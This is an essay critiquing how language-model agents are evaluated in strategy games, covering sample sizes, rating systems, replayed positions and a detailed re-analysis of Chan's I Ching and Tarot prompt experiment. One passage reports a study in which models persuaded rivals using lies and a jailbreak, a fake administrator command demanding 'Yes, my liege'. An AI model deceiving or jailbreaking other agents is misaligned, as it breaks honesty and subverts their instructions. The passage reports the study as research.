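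The prompts differ more than Xie and colleagues suggest when they call them nearly equivalent. The gladiator prompt calls for winning through "RUTHLESS tactical brilliance", while the friendly one includes the phrase "no pressure" and describes folding as a way to save chips. A model could reasonably bet more often after reading the gladiator prompt. Some of the reversals may also be luck. Running the tournament twice with the same prompt would show how much the ranking changes by chance.

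A prompt that helps one model can also hurt another. When the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini's improved prompt and lessons to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini did better in all three games they tried. Grok 4 Fast gained 23 points in one bargaining game but lost 8 in Briscola and 6 in Kuhn Poker, where it was already strong. The researchers write in *MEMO*'s lay summary for ICML that much of the gap in performance comes from better instructions and strategies, not a smarter model. The evidence comes mainly from two older, fairly weak models, and the mixed results with Grok suggest that stronger ones have less to gain.

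Researchers who can run 130 Diplomacy games per model would learn more from 26 games with each of five prompts than from 130 games with one. They should then check whether the models' ranking holds under all five.

### Getting more out of each game

Recording final supply centres instead of wins cuts the number of games a study needs. In the first section's example, four players finished with 12, 10, 7 and 5 centres and three were eliminated, so the standard deviation among the seven was close to five centres. If a player's results vary that much from game to game, detecting an average gain of three centres takes about 45 games per condition, compared with the 130 needed to detect a doubled win rate.

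The advantage shows in the results of a no-press Diplomacy bot from before the era of chatbots. According to *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), the bot played 116 games, nearly all of them against people, and won 16 outright. Those wins alone suggest a true rate of anywhere from 8 to 21 per cent, and the average player on webDiplomacy wins about 8 per cent. But the bot also drew 43 games. A score that gives credit for draws put it at 26.6 per cent, give or take 3.2 points, against a human average of 14.3. The gap is almost four times the margin. (The games don't all test exactly the same player, because the developers fixed bugs and improved the bot along the way.)

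Supply centre counts have drawbacks as a measure. A player can grab two centres on the last turn without having played well until then, and a cautious player can finish with a respectable number but no chance of winning. Yao and colleagues also count all the regions a player controls at the end, which is a finer measure, but many of those regions have no value in themselves.

A more ambitious approach is to estimate each player's chance of winning throughout the game. Chen and colleagues trained several prediction models to do this from the position on any turn, using their Civilization games and 194 others in which the built-in AI played itself. They average a player's estimates over the game, giving later turns more weight, and compare the result with that of the strongest player. They then correct for the civilization each player had. In 27 per cent of the games, the eventual winner hadn't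 been the strongest player on this measure, so they adjusted the figures to put the winner on top.

They checked whether the game's running score alone could predict the winner. It did so well when someone won by conquest, but poorly when the win came through science, culture or diplomacy, because those winners often don't lead on points. Their best model used 23 facts about the position, such as technology and population, as well as the score. Given an eventual winner and a loser, it gave the winner the better chance 86.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for the score alone. When they trained it without games that included language models and tested it on those games, or the other way round, its accuracy fell to 84.4 per cent.

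Diplomacy needs a prediction model less than Civilization does, since the only way to win is to collect supply centres, which are easy to count. A model could still account for dangers that the count misses, such as when a power with ten centres has three hostile neighbours. It could be trained on the large archive of games between people, but it might then misjudge games between language models, which hold far more often and make more illegal orders than experienced players.

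Progress measures also reduce only one kind of luck. They distinguish a narrow defeat from a hopeless one, but they don't correct for neighbours who happened to be friendly in a particular game. Chen and colleagues tested how many games their method needs by adding one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating in one setup settled within 20 games. Qwen 3.5 started with a few strong results and a rating of about 1550, fell to 1450 after 20 games, and was around 1425 after 50 to 60. Kimi K2.5's rating kept changing until about game 40. After only ten games, Qwen would have ranked well above the built-in AI, which is rated 1500, but its rating after 50 to 60 games was well below.

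*CivBench* (2026), a different benchmark with the same name that uses Civilization VI, records which information agents look up and whether they carry out their plans. These records help explain why a model did badly, but they don't replace a measure of how well it did.

### Ratings for many players

A rating system combines results from many games into one number per player, even if some pairs have never met. The best known is Elo, which chess players use. If player A has a rating d points above B, A's expected share of wins is

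1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For Patel's gap of 430 points, the formula gives 1 ÷ 1.084, or 92 per cent. His figure for Astra and Opus 4.6 therefore comes from the ratings, not from a count of games between the two. Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact percentage depends on the formula being accurate for very unequal teams.

Ratings make better use of a small number of games because they combine results against every opponent. The Decoder describes a benchmark based on Werewolf, another game of hidden roles, in which every pair of models played ten games per role. For two equal models, those 20 games give a margin of error of about 150 rating points either way on the gap between them. If seven models took part, each would play 120 games, and the margin for its rating against the field would shrink to about 60 points.

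Diplomacy has seven players and no teams, so researchers have to adapt the method. Chen and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which, like Elo, gives each player a strength. The chance that A finishes ahead of B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths, so an eight-player game can be treated as a set of comparisons between pairs. TrueSkill estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. Xie and colleagues used it to choose between prompts, subtracting the uncertainty from the skill so that a prompt with three wins in three games didn't automatically rank above one with a long record. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes a public leaderboard for Werewolf that lists each model's rating beside its average cost per game.

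All of these systems depend on assumptions that Diplomacy strains:

- **One number describes a player's skill.** If a model's results change with its opponents, no single rating is right for every table.
- **Comparisons within a game are separate pieces of evidence.** A seven-player game contains 21 pairs, but if Austria collapses in the second year, it loses six comparisons for the same reason. Counting all 21 as independent makes the margins of error look too small.
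- **Skill doesn't change.** Chen and colleagues assume this because their players keep no memory from game to game. For players that do, they suggest a system that takes the order of the games into account, such as OpenSkill.
- **The opponents stay comparable.** Ratings are relative to the set of players and the schedule, so a rating of 1500 in one study means nothing in another.

A model's rating also depends on its setup. Chen and colleagues tested each model in two setups, one with a plain report on the game and one with briefings prepared by a weaker model. The briefings raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 67 points and Qwen 3.5's by 75, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 99. With the plain report, Sonnet was only 61 points ahead of Kimi.

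### Why thousands of orders don't help

Researchers with few games usually still have many orders. A player with six units gives 12 orders a year, or 300 in a game that runs to 1925 and 6,000 over 20 such games. If 45 per cent of those orders are holds, the margin of error on that share seems to be little more than one percentage point, so even a small difference between two prompts looks convincing.

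The 6,000 orders depend on one another, though. A supported attack takes at least two orders that make sense only together. A unit that holds Munich this turn because France is next door will probably hold it next turn for the same reason. The harness may also show the player its earlier orders, which models tend to repeat. Over a whole game, a player that made peace early will hold often, and one under attack from three sides will hold for other reasons.

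The design effect also applies to orders within a game, as it does to games within a campaign. With 300 orders per game and a correlation of only 0.1 between them, it is about 31, so the 6,000 orders are equivalent to fewer than 200 independent ones. The true margin of error is about seven points. Longer games with more units hardly reduce it, because at that correlation a game can never be equivalent to more than ten independent orders. If the 20 games also form a single campaign, all the orders share one history, and the study has only one independent observation for comparing prompts.

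Counts of orders describe what happened in the games, such as how often a model broke the rules or supported its allies, and can suggest why one player did better than another. To find out how a model decides in a given situation, researchers need separate answers to the same question, which they can get by replaying one saved turn many times. Duffy and colleagues estimate that replaying a turn takes about one-eightieth of the computation of playing a full game.

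## Replaying the same position many times

In a fixed-position test, researchers ask a model for its next move many times from the same saved position. The board, messages and notes are the same each time, so researchers can treat the answers as repeated trials and count how often the model chooses each move.

### How the test works

Suppose France must decide whether to leave its home centre of Brest empty, relying on England's promise to stay out of the English Channel. A researcher saves the game just before France gives its orders and sends the model the same prompt 100 times. The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random those choices are.

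The researcher then deletes England's promise from the prompt and asks 100 more times. A further 100 answers to the original prompt show how much the results move when nothing has changed. The results might look like this:

| Prompt | Answers that leave Brest empty |
|---|---|
| Original | 62 of 100 |
| Original, asked again | 57 of 100 |
| England's promise deleted | 31 of 100 |

With 100 answers to each prompt, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 14 points. That explains the five-point gap between the two identical prompts, but the drop of about 30 points is much larger and shows that France was relying on the promise. The researcher could also change the instructions or give the same prompt to another model.

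When there is no single order to look for, researchers compare whole sets of orders. If two answers give orders to the same three units and match on two of them, they contain four different orders in total and share two, so their overlap is one half. A changed prompt has had an effect if its answers overlap with the original ones clearly less than the original ones overlap with each other.

Replaying a position takes little compute compared with playing a full game. A full game to 1925 takes about 1,750 replies, which would be enough to collect 1,750 answers from one player about one position.

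### Critical State Analysis

Duffy and colleagues call their version Critical State Analysis. They replay one phase of a game 30 to 120 times, and report that 120 replays cost under $10. They used these replays to test changes to the prompt, then tried the boldest prompt in whole games. Testing cheaply on one phase before confirming in full games is sensible, but few other studies do it.

The paper describes the replayed turns as key moments and cites a 2018 robotics paper for the idea, but it gives no rule for choosing them. A researcher who picks a turn because the model betrayed an ally there may find that it does so in only five of 100 replays, which makes the original betrayal a fluke. Replaying the turn is a good way to discover this, but a few memorable turns are a poor sample of how a model usually plays.

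Replaying one board more times also doesn't show how the model plays on other boards. The design effect applies here too. If answers about the same board have a correlation of 0.3, 320 answers about one board give about as much evidence of how the model plays in general as three independent answers. Spreading the 320 answers over 40 boards, with eight on each, gives about as much evidence as 100 independent answers.

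### Persuading six enemies

Duffy and colleagues also used the method to test persuasion, in a position they built for the purpose. It is Spring 1920, and all six rivals rate Turkey as an enemy. Turkey's player has one negotiation phase to improve those ratings, and its prompt tells it which method to use: reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Here the jailbreak was a fake administrator's command that told the recipient to answer "Yes, my liege." (The paper's appendix puts France in Turkey's place.)

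DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as the persuader, and Mistral-Small played all six rivals. Each persuader used each method in 20 trials, for a total of 360 negotiations. A trial counted as a success when a rival stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

The jailbreak succeeded 31 per cent of the time and lies 11 per cent. Lies and apologies did much better than appeals to reason, empathy and fairness, which hardly worked. Duffy and colleagues also write that the jailbreak succeeded about as often as the best ordinary method but moved the ratings more than twice as far. The claim of similar success rates is hard to reconcile with the 31 and 11 per cent figures. The 11 per cent may be an average that includes GPT-4.1-mini, which had almost no success without the jailbreak, or apologies may have worked better than lies.

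The paper describes no trials in which Turkey negotiated without a set method, so nobody knows how often Mistral-Small would have softened toward Turkey anyway. The three methods that failed offer some evidence, since they suggest that rivals seldom changed their rating just because Turkey wrote to them. A larger problem is that the trials ended after the talks, before rivals gave their orders. A rival may call Turkey neutral and attack it on the same turn, so one more reply from each rival, giving its orders, would have shown whether the persuasion saved Turkey any territory.

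### LudoBench: comparing moves with a search program

Researchers can also invent positions instead of saving them from games. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) did this for Ludo, a race game in which each player rolls a die to bring four pieces round the board and home. Landing on a rival's piece sends it back to the start. Ludo isn't a territory game, but its small choices are easy to check because the model only has to say which piece to move.

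The test used 480 boards, 40 for each of 12 kinds of decision, such as whether to capture a rival's piece or bring a piece home. Six models, all from 2025 or earlier, received the rules, the positions and the roll of the die, but no list of legal moves. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never broke the rules, while Qwen2.5-7B chose an illegal move about 40 per cent of the time.

To judge the legal moves, Jain and Kumar wrote a game-theory program that looks two moves ahead. It averages over the six possible rolls, assumes rivals will choose what is best for themselves, and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula. Each of the six models picked the same piece as the program on only 40 to 46 per cent of the boards. Jain and Kumar conclude that more than half of every model's decisions were strategically suboptimal.

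Two opposite styles of play are not visible in the averages. The table shows how often each player, including one that picks legal moves at random, made the program's usual choice in four kinds of decision.

| Decision and the program's usual choice | Program | Random moves | Claude 3.5 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring a piece home or capture: bring it home | 100% | 53% | 88% | 0% |
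| Start a new piece or advance an old one: start a new one | 100% | 78% | 5% | 88% |
| Capture or enter the home path: capture | 98% | 35% | 20% | 72% |
| Capture or move to a safe square: capture | 98% | 63% | 66% | 10% |

Across these four, Haiku makes the program's choice about 45 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-Chat about 43 and the random player about 57. The models' low agreement therefore comes from strong preferences that are wrong on many boards by the program's standard, not from near misses.

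The program is itself a modest standard, since it won only 59 per cent of 200 games against a simple rule that captures whenever it can. The program and the rule disagree completely about whether to capture or bring a piece home. The agreement score also counts a slightly inferior move the same as a blunder. Since the program calculates a value for every move, the average value lost per decision would be a better measure. Nothing similar exists for Diplomacy with negotiation, where the best order depends on what six other players have privately agreed.

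### A grudge on an unchanged board

In one of the 12 groups in LudoBench, the models see each board twice with only one sentence changed. The sentence states either that there have been no earlier conflicts or that a rival captured one of their pieces. Qwen-Plus chose a different move on 33 per cent of the boards and DeepSeek-Chat on 20 per cent. The other four models changed between 0 and 6 per cent of their moves.

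These figures don't establish that Qwen-Plus was taking revenge. Its move changed on 13 of the 40 boards (33 per cent), but the number of retaliatory captures rose only from 27 to 32. Even if none of the changes were away from retaliation, chance would produce a shift this lopsided about 6 per cent of the time.

Jain and Kumar also ran the models at a temperature of zero, so each model always gave its most likely answer. If a model is almost evenly split between two moves, a trivial change of wording can switch its answer, and the test counts this as a complete change. Sampling many answers at a higher temperature would show that the probability of a move had fallen only from, say, 51 to 49 per cent. Replacing the first harmless sentence with another would show how many moves change because of trivial wording alone.

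When told to play cautiously, Haiku chose to capture rather than move to safety more often, 88 per cent of the time against 66. A researcher can catch this kind of reversal in minutes by using fixed boards. But these tests don't show whether it makes Haiku lose more games, because Jain and Kumar didn't have the models play any.

### What a single move leaves out

A fixed-position test stops before anyone replies, so small differences have no time to add up. No rival takes advantage of a mistake, no ally takes offence, and the player writes no notes that it will read later.

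Suppose a player leaves a threatened home centre empty in 1 per cent of its turns under prompt A and 3 per cent under prompt B. In 100 replays of a typical turn, a researcher would expect one such mistake with prompt A and three with prompt B, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 770 replays with each prompt. Over 25 turns, however, the player makes the mistake at least once in 22 per cent of games with prompt A and 53 per cent with prompt B. If a neighbour usually punishes the mistake, the two prompts will produce very different results.

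Changing a prompt can also affect later turns through the player's notes. For example, asking for shorter summaries may not change this turn's orders, but three turns later the player may no longer have a record of a promise it made.

Replays can also show an order changing completely when the change has little effect on the game. Suppose one prompt makes England move its army from Liverpool to Yorkshire in Spring 1901, and another makes it choose Edinburgh. An English fleet in the North Sea can carry the army to Norway in the Fall from either province, so England often ends the year in the same position. The difference matters mainly if France moves a fleet into the English Channel, since only an army in Yorkshire can move back to defend London. Chan found something comparable in 960 replies about saved positions on the Warring States map, where Tarot cards changed which moves a player chose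 but not how often it held.

### Branching a game from a saved position

A researcher can save a position, copy it, change one thing in some of the copies, and continue play from each. This is a middle course between studying a single move and studying a whole game. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses this method in a physics simulation, running one copy unchanged and another with a single change. Because the two copies have identical pasts, any difference between them comes from the change.

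One pair of copies is enough in a simulation that always continues the same way unless somebody interferes. Diplomacy's rules are just as predictable, but language models aren't, so two untouched copies of a game will differ within a turn or two. The researcher therefore needs many copies of each version.

The saved file also has to contain more than the board. *WhatIf* (2026), a system for simulating crowds of language-model agents, stores every agent's prompt history, state and messages after each round, so that a copy can resume from that point. In *SocioVerse2* (2026), another social simulation, agents in a new branch keep their memories from the original. A Diplomacy branch would similarly need each player's diary, goals and ratings, because restoring only the units would leave the seven players with no memory of their earlier dealings.

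What a researcher can change depends on when they save the game. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) tests agents in conversation and saves each one just before the user's reply, so researchers can try different replies without rerunning the earlier turns. In Diplomacy, a researcher could save the game before England's message arrives, then have England promise peace in half of the copies and threaten war in the rest.

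The table shows roughly what 40 runs would cost, 20 for each of two versions, if a full game has 50 turns and every turn costs the same.

| Each run covers | Turns per run | Cost of 40 runs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 1 | 0.8 full games | The decision itself |
| Two years | 4 | 3.2 full games | The rivals' first responses |
| 1911 to 1925 | 30 | 24 full games | The effect on the final result |
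| A whole game | 50 | 40 full games | Whether such positions arise at all |

Two-year branches look like the best value because they are long enough for a neighbour to take an empty centre, or for an ally to react to a broken promise, and they cost less than a tenth as much as full games.

Branches from one position, like replayed turns, can't show whether a change has the same effect in other positions. A player that receives a new prompt halfway through a game also has the diary it wrote under the old one. Since models tend to continue the pattern of earlier moves, a prompt encouraging bold play may have less effect when introduced in 1911 than at the start of the game.

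### Removing one link from the map

Researchers can change the board as well as the prompt. On the Warring States map, the state of Chu can move from its capital, Ying, into Three Gorges, a province that borders two of Qin's three home centres. In one of Chan's campaigns, Qin won none of its ten games. Chan traced this to early attacks by Chu through Three Gorges, and proposed deleting only the link between Ying and Three Gorges, so that Chu would need a longer route. If the explanation is right, Chu should break into Qin's home centres far less often, and Qin should win three to five games in ten. If Qin recovers but Chu breaks in as often as before, something else was the cause.

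Chan has not run this experiment, and ten games would barely be enough. Even if every game were independent, a rise from no wins to three would happen by chance about one time in five, and a rise to four about one time in eleven.

Removing the Three Gorges link should also help Qin under any prompt. Chan wanted to know why Qin did worse under one prompt than under another, so the researcher would need four groups of games, with and without the link under each prompt. If the prompt affects Qin's results through what happens at Three Gorges, the gap between the prompts should shrink when the link is removed.

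The same idea would work on the standard Diplomacy map. Venice and Trieste are the only home centres of different powers that border each other, so deleting that border would help show how much of Austria's trouble comes from Italy. But models probably know the standard map from training, so an Italian player might keep ordering its army from Venice to Trieste. The engine would reject the order, and Austria would look safer partly because Italy was wasting its turns.

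## One experiment examined: seven states and 61 games

Augustin Chan's experiment combines a territory game on the Warring States map with campaigns that use stored notes. Over 61 games, Chan varied the instructions that one of the seven players read before giving its orders, and different states tended to win under different versions. The conclusion is easier to check than most because Chan's preprint, revised in June 2026, includes many of the figures that count against it.

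Chan is an independent researcher interested in the I Ching, the ancient Chinese book of divination. In *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence*, Chan (2026) found that the traditional order of the book's 64 figures has unusual statistical properties but does not improve neural network training. The game experiment uses the same book as a prompt.

### The map and the players

The map has 46 territories, 27 of them supply centres, and a state wins outright by holding 14. Chu starts with four centres, Qin, Zhao and Qi with three each, and Han, Wei and Yan with two each. The other eight centres start with no owner. A game lasts at most 20 rounds and ends early if no centre changes hands for three rounds in a row, which Chan calls a stalemate.

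All seven players are copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each state always has the same persona, so the effects of seat and persona can't be separated. Only the player of Han, the weakest state, gets a different prompt from one condition to the next. Every round, Han's prompt includes one of these texts:

- **Plain reflection** (the control) asks what threatens Han most, which neighbours may attack or help, and which territory matters most.
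- **I Ching** gives a hexagram, one of the book's six-line figures, which the software draws by imitating the traditional casting of yarrow stalks. A judgement and a commentary come with it. The player must say what the hexagram means for its position before it gives orders.
- **Tarot** deals three cards, for the situation, a hidden influence and a recommended posture. Each card has a meaning and a label such as "retreat" or "hold".
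- **Scrambled text** is the I Ching prompt with the words of the commentary in random order.

Two more conditions split the I Ching version into its parts. The control has 11 games and each of the other five conditions has 10. The other six players never see Han's extra text, so they can react only to Han's messages and orders.

The four texts differ in more ways than their labels suggest. The control is itself strategic advice, so Han always plays with some extra text. Tarot cards come with explicit advice, while the I Ching leaves the player to work out what to do. The scrambling program split the text at spaces, which Classical Chinese doesn't have, so the original Chinese judgement often survived intact. Claude can read Classical Chinese, and the scrambled prompt also kept the hexagram's name, such as "Peace".

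A settings change also altered the I Ching text during its campaign, so the player saw only the hexagram's number in the first six games and the full text in the last four. Chan reports that the player correctly filled in the missing text from its training.

### The memory bank

Each condition is one campaign. After a game the player writes down lessons, and the harness adds them to a memory bank. An entry contains a situation, a lesson for it and the player's confidence in that lesson. One entry from the I Ching campaign reads, "A small state must cling to terrain and position, not merely to promises."

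Before a game in that campaign, Han's prompt listed eight such entries ahead of the board description. The highest entry number among the printed examples is 225, which suggests that the bank held far more lessons than a prompt could include. The player's memory therefore depends on which entries the software picks as well as on what happened.

In the I Ching campaign, the player also wrote its lessons in terms of hexagrams, so the I Ching reached Han's player through both the new hexagram each round and the notes. Chan empties the bank between campaigns.

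### Who won

The table gives the results for the four main conditions. Qi's single win under Tarot and Qin's single win under scrambled text are deduced from totals and p-values that Chan reports.

| Han's prompt | Games | Qin won | Qi won | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reflection | 11 | 1 | 0 | Yan 7, Zhao 2, Chu 1 |
| I Ching | 10 | 0 | 1 | Yan 4, Chu 4, one draw |
| Tarot | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 games |
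| Scrambled text | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 games |

Chan tested the whole table by shuffling the 41 results among the four prompts many times. About one shuffle in a thousand produced differences as large as the real ones. Chan concludes that the weakest player can change who wins without ever winning itself, and that evaluating an AI agent only by its own results can miss important effects. Chan also conjectures that any small, lasting bias in one agent's reasoning could spread through a group in this way, but has tested only the texts above.

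The winner was usually the state that was ahead when the game reached its 20-round limit. The control games lasted 19.6 rounds on average and the I Ching games 20.0, so nearly all of them ran to the end. A state that led by one centre counts the same as one that had conquered half the map, so a late capture could move a game from one column of the table to another. Final supply centre counts for all seven states would show how close the games were.

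### Half an I Ching

Chan ran the two extra conditions to find out which part of the I Ching prompt mattered. In one, Han's player received a hexagram every round but wrote ordinary notes between games. In the other, it wrote its notes in terms of hexagrams but received none during play. The table shows how many games ended in a stalemate.

| | Ordinary notes between games | I Ching notes between games |
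|---|---|---|
| No hexagram during play | 0 of 11 (control) | 6 of 10 |
| Hexagram every round | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 (full I Ching) |

Nine of the 20 games with only the hexagrams or only the I Ching notes ended in stalemate, while none did with both. The games with only one were also shorter, averaging 15 to 16 rounds. With hexagrams alone, Chu won three games, Yan won one and six were draws. With I Ching notes alone, Qi won three, Yan won two, Chu and Wei won one each, and three were draws.

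Chan calls this the strongest statistical result in the experiment. Shuffling the games produces a pattern this extreme only about five times in 100,000. Chan suggests that hexagrams alone make Han's play erratic, so its neighbours turn defensive, while I Ching notes alone have no effect, so Han behaves much like the control. On this account, only the two together produce lively games. The claim about notes alone is hard to accept, because the control had no stalemates in 11 games, and a Han that played like the control should not have caused stalemates in six games out of ten.

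The four results in the table come from four campaigns, and a campaign can settle into a habit of peace for reasons unrelated to its prompt. If two of the four happened to do so, the results would look like an effect of the prompt, whichever two they were. In two of the six possible pairs, the stalemates fall in opposite corners of the table, as they did here, and the two halves of the prompt seem to interact. In the other four pairs, the stalemates fill a row or a column, and one half of the prompt seems to cause or prevent them.

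A change in the software or the model service could also explain the stalemates. They occurred only in the two half-prompt campaigns, which Chan added when revising the preprint. The first version covered only the four main conditions, so a change between the two versions would have affected only the half-prompt campaigns. There is no evidence of such a change, but running a new control campaign alongside them would have ruled it out.

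### Tarot, Qin and three p-values

The most striking pattern in the winner table is that Qin won half the Tarot games. It won only 2 of the 31 games in the other three conditions combined, a difference that is significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.006). Compared with the control alone, where Qin won 1 of 11 games, the difference falls just short of that level (p = 0.064).

Combining three conditions is reasonable only if they are interchangeable, but Chan's own test of the whole table is meant to show that they differ. The control is the natural comparison for testing whether Tarot cards do something that ordinary reflection doesn't. Chan acknowledges the problem and considers the link between scrambled text and Qi more robust, since Qi won 5 of 10 games with scrambled text and none of 11 in the control (p = 0.012).

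The result for Tarot and Qin also changed as the data changed:

| Tarot games in the analysis | p-value |
|---|---|
| The first 6 | 0.007 |
| 10, from several campaigns | 0.091 |
| 10, from a single campaign | 0.006 |

The pattern first appeared in the first six games, so only later games could test it. The result weakened when Chan first added more games, then became strong again after Chan reran games so that all ten came from one unbroken campaign.

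Something similar happened in the control. Yan's share of wins rose from 36 to 64 per cent, or from four of 11 games to seven, after Chan replaced four games from mixed campaigns. Yan must have won at least three of the four new games and at most one of the four old ones, although Han's prompt was the same.

Chan's explanation is that unbroken memory strengthens whatever tendency a prompt creates. But if each campaign drifts towards its own favourite by accident, ten games from one campaign will also look alike, and ten from several campaigns will look mixed. Only several unbroken campaigns with the same prompt could distinguish the two explanations, and Chan has not run them. Chan does give the history of both results and presents it as a warning about small samples.

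### What the I Ching did to Qin

Chan also says the I Ching prompt shut Qin out, because Qin won none of the ten games played with it. But Qin won only one of the 11 control games. If its true chance of winning was one in 11, it would win none of ten games almost 40 per cent of the time, so the prompt may have had no effect on Qin's chances.

The rest of the I Ching result isn't clearly different from the control either. Yan won 4 of 10 games, compared with 7 of 11 in the control, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40 per cent of the time. This fits Chan's pairwise comparisons, in which only the scrambled prompt differs clearly from the others.

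Yan's results also changed during the campaign, which the total doesn't show. Yan won four of the first six games, when the prompt showed only the hexagram's number, and none of the last four, when it included the full text. Chu won two games in each part. If the order of the results were luck, all four of Yan's wins would fall in the first six games about 7 per cent of the time. The change might be due to the fuller text, the notes or chance. A single campaign can't separate these causes because the text changed while the notes were accumulating.

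### One campaign per prompt

All the p-values so far treat each game as a separate observation, but each prompt has only one campaign. If each campaign counts as one observation, the p-value for the whole winner table is 100 per cent.

If the prompts had no effect, but each campaign settled on one of four states as its usual winner because of accidents in its first few games, the four campaigns would have at least three different usual winners about two times in three. Chan's table, in which Yan, Qin and Qi each lead at least one campaign, would then be an ordinary result.

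It is unknown whether Warring States campaigns drift this much, but evidence from other games suggests they could. Liu and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same cooperation game setting could end very differently when players saw a long history. They describe play as rigid within a run and unstable from one run to the next. A campaign like that would produce ten similar games, which would be little help in predicting the next campaign.

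Chan's players read a selection of written lessons rather than a log of moves, so their campaigns may drift less. Chan cites Liu and colleagues to support the view that memory has more influence than the current prompt. If that is right, it's also a reason to expect campaigns with the same prompt to end differently.

### Looking for a cause in Han's behaviour

Han's prompt could only have changed who won by changing what Han did. The table shows what happened to Han in the four main conditions.

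| | Plain reflection | I Ching | Tarot | Scrambled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han survived | 4 of 11 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Most centres Han held in a game, on average | 2.45 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 2.10 |
| Average length of Han's reasoning, in characters | 309 | 449 | 456 | 633 |

Han's reasoning was longest under the scrambled text, probably because the player tried to make sense of it, but longer reasoning didn't bring more territory. With Tarot cards Han grew slightly larger than in the other conditions, although about 78 per cent of its orders were defensive. Chan says that this growth provoked the neighbours into eliminating Han, but also that Han's passivity left a gap for Qin to fill. Both could be true at different points in a game, but in the second version of the preprint Chan presents such explanations only as untested hypotheses.

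Chan first thought that Han helped its neighbours more under the I Ching prompt and so slowed Qin down. The game records didn't support this. Han cooperated too rarely to have mattered, and Qin also won nothing in the campaign with I Ching notes alone, where Han didn't cooperate at all.

The content of the texts doesn't explain the results either. Neither the hexagram nor the card that Han's player drew predicted its orders (p = 0.95 and 0.69). If the player had followed the advice, a card labelled "retreat" should have led to more retreats.

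Chan tested the prompts outside a campaign by collecting 960 replies about saved positions from a model that had no memory and no other players to deal with. The I Ching and Tarot prompts made the reasoning about a third longer, but the share of hold orders didn't change reliably (p = 0.45). Tarot changed which moves the model chose (p = 0.021), while the I Ching had no reliable effect on them (p = 0.60).

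Chan suggests that a model trained mostly on Western text may respond more to a Western oracle, and proposes repeating the test with Chinese models that reason in Chinese. The Tarot prompt's explicit labels are a simpler explanation. The two oracles may also not differ in effect, since a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other don't establish a difference between them.

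Chan concludes from the 960 replies that the effect on winners must come from memory and from the interaction of seven players. That may be right, since a test of single moves can't detect a prompt that works through notes and messages. But the replies are just as consistent with a prompt that has no effect. The test ruled out the most obvious way for Han's prompt to affect who wins, and the evidence for the remaining ways comes only from the campaigns themselves.

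### Chu's road into Qin

Chan traced Qin's failures to Chu after dropping the idea that Han slowed Qin down. In one campaign, Chu broke into Qin's home centres through the province of Three Gorges in all ten games, usually by the fourth or fifth round. Early invasion by Chu, the largest state, is a plausible reason for Qin's poor results.

Chu invaded more often in games with a greater memory depth (p = 0.006). When Chan compared games of equal depth, Han's prompt made no detectable difference to the invasions (p = 0.55). The share of games with an invasion ranged from 40 to 100 per cent across campaigns. Chu's own instructions were the same in every condition, and Chan doesn't know why it attacked earlier in some.

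This follow-up is stronger evidence against the original explanation than for a new one. The test of memory depth also treats each game as a separate observation, and anything that changes steadily over a campaign would look like an effect of depth. Each of the four main campaigns began with an empty bank and ran for 10 or 11 games, so they all passed through about the same depths. Depth could therefore explain why late games differ from early ones, but not why Qin won five games in one campaign and none in another.

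The p-value of 0.55 doesn't prove that the prompt has no influence on Chu, because the study has too few games to rule out a moderate one. The range from 40 to 100 per cent does show that campaigns of this game can differ greatly in something that affects the outcome.

Chan has published summary data and the scripts behind the tables and figures, so others can redo the statistics. Anyone can also watch replays of individual games online. Chan is withholding the full messages and prompts because of planned creative works, so outsiders can't read the negotiations to see whether Han's messages changed what Chu or Qin decided.

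### What Han's seat hides

Han won none of the 61 games. Chan takes this, together with the similar survival rates, as evidence that none of the prompts helped Han. But we can't tell from win counts whether a prompt helped a side that almost never wins. If a prompt tripled Han's chance of winning from 1 to 3 per cent, Han would still have about a three-in-four chance of winning none of ten games.

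Survival is a better measure, but there are too few games to use it. Han survived in 36 per cent of the control games and 50 per cent of the I Ching games. If these were the true rates, a researcher would need about 200 independent games per condition to detect the difference reliably. The I Ching prompt may therefore have improved Han's survival considerably, or reduced it.

Han's seat may not be hopeless. Yan also starts with two centres and won seven of the control games. One of Han's home centres, Zheng, borders three centres that nobody owns at the start, yet Han's peak in the control games averaged fewer than two and a half centres. Stronger neighbours may have reached the free centres first, or Han's player may have been too cautious to take them. Chan describes language models in general as playing like turtles. Finding out which explanation is right would require giving Han a bolder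 persona or another model.

The claim that the weakest player can reshape the game is also limited because only Han received the new texts. The experiment therefore can't show whether Han's weakness mattered. The same text in Qin's or Yan's prompt might have a larger effect on who wins, and might also help the player that received it.

### What stands, and what would settle the rest

Several findings don't depend on the disputed comparison between campaigns. The memory-free test found no change in caution, although it covers one model and a limited set of positions. The texts that Han's player drew didn't steer its orders. Chan's own evidence contradicts the original explanation, that Han's cooperation held Qin back. Chu did invade Qin in these games, and how often it did so varied widely between campaigns.

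The four main campaigns had different winners, even with the same model in the same seats. That is useful to anyone planning a campaign study, whatever the cause. But when each campaign is counted as one observation, no evidence supports the claim that the prompts caused the difference.

The easiest useful next step is to repeat the control, running four more campaigns of ten games with plain reflection to see how much campaigns vary when nothing changes. If Yan won most games in all five control campaigns, the different results under Tarot and scrambled text would look much more like real effects. If Qin led one control campaign and Qi another, ordinary variation between campaigns would be enough to explain those differences.

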